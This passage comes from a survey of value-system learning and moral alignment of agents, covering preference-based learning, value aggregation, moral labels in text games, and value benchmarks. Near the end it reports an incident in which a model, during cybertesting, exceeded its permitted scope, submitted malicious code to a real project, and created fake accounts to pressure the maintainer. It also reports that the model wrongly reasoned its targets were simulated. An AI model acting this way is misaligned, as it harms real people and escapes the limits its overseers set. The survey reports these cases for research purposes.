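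Most of the groups' policies weren't quite optimal. In the firefighter task, 47.1% of them lay exactly on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. The others were usually close. The largest loss averaged 0.17, while missions on the front score between about 4 and 7.5 on each value. Sometimes two groups with different preferences ended up with the same policy, so separating them didn't change the agent's behaviour.

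### Why the fixed dataset failed

With the fixed dataset alone, the learned value systems matched 91.5% of the firefighters' test comparisons, almost as many as PbMORL's. But policies trained on the learned rewards were useless.

The test comparisons check the rewards only on the kinds of trajectory already in the dataset. Training a policy on those rewards favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that the dataset hardly covers and the rewards overrate. For example, the true professionalism reward for updating one's knowledge of the building is 1 the first time and −1 every time after that. If the learned reward missed this change, a firefighter could get the highest score by updating its knowledge for the entire mission.

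A loss of 46.7 is consistent with this kind of behaviour. Good missions end after about ten steps, but a firefighter who never finishes has 50 steps and loses 1 on both values for each pointless action.

New questions correct such mistakes because they cover the current policy's behaviour. Once a firefighter starts repeating a pointless action, the next round of questions includes those missions, and agents rate them badly. The program then lowers the reward for such missions, and the policy has to improve.

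This method needs a very large number of answers. With the settings in the supplement to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, 11 of the 15 firefighter agents each compare 300 pairs of missions every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That is an average of about 88,000 pairs per agent. At one pair per minute, a real firefighter would need nearly 1,500 hours. The researchers acknowledge that real applications will need fewer questions. A person could at least answer these questions, since each agent reports only its own priorities, whereas PbMORL may ask which mission is better under any set of weights.

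### Swiss train travellers

An earlier version of the method learns groundings and groups for single choices and doesn't train policies. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* tests it on real data from 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains.

A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the travellers' choices on average, two reproduced 81.5%, and three reproduced 84.5%. The researchers preferred three. Even the two most similar of the three systems disagreed on about 43% of the choices.

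| Main value | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Travellers | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 38 | 81.6% |

The program had no information about why people were travelling, but the groups make sense. Business travellers were 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers were 16% of the cost group and 8% of the sample. People in the cost group also had lower incomes.

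The weight on comfort is harder to interpret. The researchers defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the program could rank either route as more comfortable. With only one group, it put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that it exploited this freedom. If so, its measure of "comfort" partly reflected whichever routes travellers chose.

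Differences between people may also explain less than the three groups suggest. The researchers trained a network of the same design on everyone's choices without tying it to the three values. Using one reward for all 388 travellers, it reproduced 96.4% of their choices. This suggests that most of the errors came from modelling choices as a weighted sum of three values, not from merging people with different priorities. But the network may also have memorised many choices, since no two travellers compared the same pair of trips.

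### One value system for everyone

Sometimes a society needs a single answer. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, merge individual value systems by finding the one that minimises

U_p = [Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ[j] − R_S[j]|^p]^(1/p),

where Rᵢ[j] is person *i*'s number for item *j*, such as the rank of a value, R_S[j] is the merged number and wᵢ is the person's influence. The parameter *p* determines whose disagreement matters most. If everyone has equal influence, *p* = 1 gives the median, *p* = 2 gives the average, and *p* = ∞ gives the midpoint between the two most extreme people.

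To see who loses, suppose Ben and Chloe leave the toy society and two people exactly like Ana join. The four weights on speed are now 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| *p* | Merged weight on speed | Ana and the two like her get | Dev gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4 of 4 choices | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

With *p* = 1, the one person in the minority loses everything, and with *p* = ∞, the other three give up half their choices for that person's sake. Splitting the four people into two groups would give them all everything they want, provided each group can have its own policy.

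Lera-Leri and colleagues applied their method to survey data on how 34 European countries weigh religiosity against permissiveness. With *p* = ∞, the merged weight on religiosity is 0.58, halfway between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), so the other 32 countries have no effect on it. If countries count in proportion to their population, the merged result ranks permissiveness first with *p* = 1 but religiosity first with *p* = 3.

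They also used data from 795 residents of a Dutch municipality who had explained their views on six energy policies. The researchers estimated which of five values each resident considered relevant to each policy. With *p* = 1, the merged table linked no value to any policy, because no link had majority support. With *p* = ∞, every link was 0.5, because each had at least one resident for it and one against.

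### Agreements that people can refuse

Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form several agreements and stay out of those they can't accept. Each person has a weight for each value, a table of how well each option serves each value, and a limit on how far an agreement may differ from either. Two people are linked as long as each is within the other's limit. At every step, each person's position moves towards those of the people they are linked to and is pulled back towards their original view, more strongly for values they care about more. The people who remain connected converge on a common value system.

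With a slightly larger version of the Dutch data, covering 876 residents, the strictest limits produced 45 groups, the next two settings produced 8 and 3, and the loosest produced 1. The separate agreements left fewer people with a value system far from their own than the *p* = 1 merger of Lera-Leri and colleagues did. The *p* = ∞ merger avoided the worst results for the table of options and values, but it left most people worse off than the separate agreements did.

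People whom nobody joins lose out under this approach. With the strictest limits, many of the 45 groups had only one member, who kept their own value system but had no agreement with anyone. The limits came from the spread of views in the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much real residents would concede.

SVSL-P, by contrast, puts every agent into a group, whether or not the agent fits there. Because representativeness is an average, it can stay high even if a few people with unusual priorities are poorly represented.

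Neither approach solves the problem of decisions that apply to everyone. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in areas where different groups live. That works for solar panels on roofs, but not for deciding whether the whole municipality should become a major energy supplier, an option that one of their eight groups ranked first and another ranked last.

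### Do people agree on what values mean?

No experiment with SVSL-P or its predecessor tests the assumption of shared meanings. The simulated firefighters and drivers had identical groundings by design, and in the train study the researchers defined the values themselves without asking the travellers.

The survey data suggest that the assumption can fail. On a scale from −1 to 1, religious people in Georgia rated divorce at −0.50 and those in Denmark at 0.53. Lera-Leri and colleagues interpret these numbers as how far divorce promotes or demotes religiosity. But respondents were judging whether divorce can be justified, and a religious Dane might think it can while still thinking it goes against religion. The Dutch data are ambiguous too. The most common link, between leadership and having the municipality take charge, applied to only 45.2% of residents, but the researchers inferred these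 links from the reasons people gave, and someone who didn't mention leadership may still have thought it relevant.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate what happens if the assumption fails with an example of four friends who choose between a private car and car sharing, and rate both on power, tradition and safety from 1 to 7. One friend gives the private car 7 on every value and car sharing 1. Another does the reverse. No change in weights could bring these two to the same choice. If we average all four friends' ratings, car sharing is at least as good as the private car on every value, so no weights would favour the private car, which the first friend prefers.

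Coherence would reveal this problem. If we count a tie as disagreeing with a strict preference, the best shared ranking of the two options has a coherence of 0.5 for power, 0.5 for safety and 0.75 for tradition. A designer who saw an average of 0.58 would know not to rely on a common grounding.

Smaller disagreements are easier to miss. Ana's choices fit a weight of 0.9 on speed, but she thinks the electric car in pair 4 is the less sustainable option. She might care about sustainability as much as Ben does and choose the faster trip in that pair because she considers it greener as well. With a shared grounding, the program would infer that she cares less about sustainability than Ben, and the designer would have little reason to doubt it after seeing a coherence of 0.97.

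The train study acknowledges that a shared grounding may not exist in multicultural societies. The later paper argues that we need one to compare value systems, since it means little to say that Ana gives sustainability less weight than Ben if they mean different things by it. A designer could keep the comparison meaningful by splitting a disputed value in two, for example into "low fuel use" and "low total environmental harm", and letting each group weight the two separately. Agents would then have one more value to judge in every comparison.

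## Language-model agents in text games with moral labels

A program can score train journeys and firefighting missions by their measurable features, but most situations in life lack such features, and people describe them in words. Researchers have therefore studied moral behaviour in text games, where they label events as theft, deception and so on. Language models then learn to recognise the same kinds of events in unlabelled situations.

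### Twenty-five adventure games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) presents Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventures by the 1980s game company Infocom. The player explores a simulated world by typing commands and earns points for solving puzzles. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every line where the player does something morally relevant.

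Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and its degree of seriousness, from 1 to 3. Murder has degree 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. "Bad" means only that something counts against the act, so Hal would commit theft of degree 2 by taking the insulin, even though it saves his life.

The *immorality* score of a playthrough is the sum of the degrees of all bad acts towards others. Good acts don't reduce it, and an agent that does nothing scores 0, the best possible result. Because agents usually got stuck early, Hendrycks and colleagues started them at five different places in each game. Progress is the share of the points remaining from the starting place that the agent earns.

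| Agent | Immorality | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on points only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Same, with a moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Same, with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert's solution | 14.12 | 100% |

The agent with the true labels avoided almost all harm and lost little progress, so most of the harm in this early part of play was unnecessary. That may not hold for whole games, because the experts' solutions contain few unnecessary bad acts but still score 14.12, and 17.2% of their actions that earned points were immoral.

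The classifier reduced immorality by 39%, according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 64%. Just over half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. In three games, the agent behaved worse with the classifier than without it.

### Subtracting a penalty from an action's score

The Jiminy Cricket agent chooses a command in four steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-2, suggests commands that fit the situation.
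2. A network trained by Q-learning estimates the return Q(s, a) of each command.
3. A second language model, trained on examples of everyday moral judgements, scores how immoral the command is.
4. If this score f(a) is above a threshold τ, the agent subtracts a penalty γ from its estimate.

The adjusted estimate is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which effectively bans the command unless every alternative is banned too. The penalty applies from the start of training, so the agent did less harm throughout, whereas the agent in the civility game had to hit people to learn not to.

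They also tried deducting 0.5 from the reward after each immoral act. Even with the true labels, immorality was 1.26, compared with 0.13 under the ban. As with an ethical weight that is too low, the agent can still act immorally when the reward outweighs the deduction. However, the deduction can reflect consequences that appear only after the act, whereas the classifier receives only the command and so can't determine whether "take the lamp" is theft.

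### From adventure games to MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger benchmark of 134 interactive stories in which the player picks actions from a list. Its labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, four kinds of power (such as money and social influence), and *disutility* (lowering other characters' well-being). The violation score is based on the number of scenes in which the player commits a violation, scaled so that an agent choosing at random averages 100. Unlike Jiminy Cricket's labels, the violation labels don't distinguish degrees of severity, so a white lie adds as much to the score as a killing.

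Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, retested the benchmark's types of agent on ten of its games. The agent trained to earn points scored about two and a half times as many as a random agent, but committed 62% more violations. They then tested a method that adjusts the trained agent's choices during play without changing the agent itself.

For each label *i*, a classifier reads the scene and gives every available action a score Cᵢ(a), which is high if the label probably applies. To avoid *N* labels at once, the method computes

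P_labels(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ softmax(−Cᵢ(a))

and mixes the result with the game agent's own probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_game(a) + α P_labels(a).

*Softmax* turns scores into probabilities proportional to e raised to each score. P_game is the softmax of the agent's estimated returns, and α sets how much influence the classifiers have.

### One choice at a gate

Suppose a guard blocks a gate, and the player can kill the guard, lie to get past, or pay a toll. The made-up returns for these actions are 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The killing classifier scores the actions 3, −2 and −3, and the deception classifier scores them −2, 2 and −2.

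| Action | Game agent alone | Killing classifier alone | Mixed, α = 0.5 | Mixed, both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 67% | 0.2% | 33% | 46% |
| Lie | 24% | 27% | 26% | 19% |
| Pay the toll | 9% | 73% | 41% | 35% |

With only the killing classifier, the agent kills the guard half as often as before. Adding the deception classifier makes killing more likely again. The deception classifier scores killing the guard as not deceptive and gives it nearly half of its probability, which raises the average for that action. If the method added the two classifiers' scores before applying softmax, paying the toll would get 99% of P_labels.

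Mujtaba and colleagues found fewer violations overall when they minimised two labels together, so this reversal is probably not typical. But they acknowledge that the method weights all labels equally, and that some applications would need to prioritise some labels over others.

Jiminy Cricket's rule handles the same choice differently. With the killing classifier alone, the returns become −7 for killing, 2 for lying and 1 for paying, so the agent lies. Adding the lying classifier lowers the return for lying to −8, so the agent pays the toll. If paying were not an option, the agent would kill the guard, because killing and lying have the same penalty and killing earns more points.

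### What shaping costs

In the table, "penalty in training" is MACHIAVELLI's own method, a version of the Jiminy Cricket rule with a separate weight for each type of harm. The shaping results are averages over agents that each avoided one label.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Penalty in training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
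| Shaped during play, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Shaped during play, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Shaped during play, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Mujtaba and colleagues present shaping as a way to move an agent along the Pareto front between points and ethics. However, the agent trained with a penalty commits as many total violations as the shaped agent with α = 0.2 and earns far more points. At α = 1, the shaped agent earns no more points than a random agent.

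Part of this loss probably has nothing to do with ethics. Mixing changes every choice, including harmless ones that a penalty with a threshold would leave alone. At the gate, the killing classifier gave the toll 73% and the lie 27%, although neither kills anyone. If the classifier rates all actions equally, mixing just makes the agent more random.

Shaping does better than training with a penalty on the label it targets. With α = 0.2, an agent steered away from deception had a deception score of 92, compared with 98 for the agent trained with a penalty and 142 for the one trained on points. Shaping also needs no retraining, and the same classifiers work in every game. But anyone who controls the classifiers can also use them to encourage the behaviour. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the penalised agent towards deception with α = 0.8, its deception score rose from 98 to 162.

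In these games, agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, presumably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the stories.

These agents, which read text but learned each game by trial and error, are now mainly of historical interest. The same is true of the language-model agents in that study, which used Llama 2 and scored about as many points as random play. The benchmark is still in use. In one of its games, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

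### Paying a language model to keep a norm

A developer can also train the language model itself on a moral reward, instead of correcting the agent's choices from outside. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi do this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

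They trained Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters, against an opponent that copies the model's previous move. The prompt showed the payoffs and the last round, but called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about the famous game. The model learned from one of four rewards:

- *Game*: its own points.
- *Deontological*: −3 for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and 0 otherwise.
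- *Utilitarian*: both players' points added together.
- *Combined*: its own points, minus 3 whenever it breaks the deontological norm.

The agent received a penalty of 6 for any reply other than the two permitted moves. The next table shows how much defecting once changes the reward compared with cooperating. The figures are the same whatever the opponent does in the current round.

| Reward | Opponent cooperated last time | Opponent defected last time | What the model learned |
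|---|---|---|---|
| Game | +1 | +1 | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 | To cooperate, and almost never to break the norm |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 | To cooperate |
| Combined | −2 | +1 | To mix both moves without breaking the norm |

In the combined reward, any penalty above 1 would make the norm worth following on a single move. This is the same calculation as in ethical embedding, but it is much easier here.

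The results fit the table closely, which suggests the model learned to judge each move separately. Against this opponent, constant cooperation earns 3 points per round, while constant defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after. A selfish player who cared about the whole game should cooperate, but the model trained on its own points learned to defect.

Tennant and colleagues also switched the reward from selfish to moral halfway through training. The model then unlearned much of its selfish strategy, and in later tests it played much like the models trained only on moral rewards.

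### Did the model learn a value or a habit?

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to four other two-player games with new names for the moves. The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model always cooperated, even in a game where defecting would have given the two players more points in total. In the training game, cooperating always adds 2 to the total, so the model never needed to calculate it.

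Other tests suggest that some of the learning was tied to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the model couldn't adjust. It also tended to give the same kinds of answer to prompts that used these words but contained no payoffs. Tennant and colleagues consider the second result consistent with the values the model had learned, but a habit of choosing certain words would produce the same result. *MoralReason* similarly objects that the training and test games are too alike to show that the moral framework generalises.

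*Pedagogical Games* provides a harder test by measuring behaviour in unrelated environments. After training with explicit moral rewards on games made only of numbers, a language model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in those environments. This happened with repeated public goods games, in which members of a group decide how much to contribute to a common pot, but not with two-player reciprocity games, the type that Tennant and colleagues used. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability.

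Another variation rewards a model's reasoning instead of its moves. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) adds half of a reasoning score to the game reward. A second language model assigns this score based on criteria such as whether the reasoning is consistent with deontology and whether it supports the action. Nobody has checked these scores against human moral judgements, so the model being trained could be learning to write whatever the scoring model scores highly.

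The main argument for explicit rewards is that anyone can read one, such as "−3 for betraying a cooperator", and object to it. Tennant and colleagues warn that after ordinary training on human preferences, a model's apparent morals may be mimicry of its users. But reading the reward isn't enough to predict what the trained model will do in other settings, as the utilitarian model's behaviour shows.

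### Agents that plan with named values

The household agent of Zhang and colleagues represents seven values explicitly while it acts, and the weights on those values define its persona. In ten scenarios, it achieved a weighted value gain of 17.08, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other language-model agents given the same value descriptions.

However, its behaviour didn't match its assigned priorities any better. When a language model inferred the priorities from the actions, the match was 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the simplest of the other agents. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent balances all its values instead of exploiting one of them. It may also simply do more, since it used about 16 types of action where the others used 7 to 11, and every useful action adds to the gain.

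Much of the improvement came from having the model criticise its own plan. Without this step, the gain was 12.42. A language model calculated these gains, but 13 people who compared pairs of trajectories largely agreed with its scores.

### What models say they value and what they do

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the answers a model gives when asked about its values carry over to longer tasks. The benchmark has 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks. Each task sets two values against each other without mentioning either, and a language model scored the agent's whole trajectory for how well it served each value.

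They also turned the same material into multiple-choice questions for four models, whose priorities differed strikingly between the two formats. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found large gaps between stated preferences and choices.

An agent's values also depended on its *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Dong and colleagues ran three models in four harnesses. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, conformity ranked seventh among Schwartz's values in one harness and second in another, a difference that a test of the model alone would miss.

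Putting a target ranking of five values in the prompt had little effect on the agents. In Dong and colleagues' tests, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up in the right place, compared with one for a random ranking. Instructions stored as a "skill" inside the harness raised the average to 3.7, though that figure uses the best harness for each model.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) assigned value profiles to 1,200 simulated people in conversations between language models. Many failed to express those values from the start, which was a bigger problem than losing them later. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that agents in repeated games often failed to act morally even in an explicitly moral context, particularly when doing so reduced their payoffs.

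*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a more serious case, which involved real people. In the test, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted.

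In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation for AISI. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

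### What labels add to written principles

Developers already train many language models on written principles. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a list of rules. A label that only marks deception as wrong would add little for such a model, which can usually produce that judgement without it.

Labels are more useful when something other than the model applies them. An evaluator can count what an agent did regardless of the principles it states, and a classifier can lower the probability of an action even if the agent's own reasoning favours it. The strength of this control can also be adjusted for each use without retraining. But none of these experiments compares a model trained on principles with the same model plus a moral classifier, so how much adding the classifier would help is unknown.

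The classifiers also make many mistakes. Mujtaba and colleagues report an average accuracy of 89%, but accuracy is misleading when violations are rare. Their data contain nearly 100 examples of killing and close to 20,000 examples without it, so a classifier that never detected a killing would be right more than 99% of the time. Their classifier catches 94% of killings, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, implies that only about one in nine of the actions it flags is a killing. For unfairness, only about one in 75 flagged actions is a real case. They accept the false alarms because a missed violation seems worse. That is reasonable in a game, but an assistant that avoided every action flagged as unfair would avoid many fair ones.

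A moral label is correct only within a particular context, as the two uHelp communities' different ideas of fairness showed. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) points out that written principles still contain contested values, so they don't remove this problem.

Fiction makes the results harder to interpret. Killing a character in an adventure game harms nobody, and a capable model may distinguish the game from reality, so a high violation score could reflect willingness to play a villain. But Mythos 5 applied the same excuse to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

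Finally, an agent can do harm that no label covers. Mujtaba and colleagues left out broken promises and vandalism because they were rare in the games, so their shaping did not directly discourage either. MACHIAVELLI's labels describe what the player does in a single scene. The fake accounts would probably count as deception, but the labels could leave out the damage from malicious code, which could come weeks later, on the computers of people who never appear in the story.
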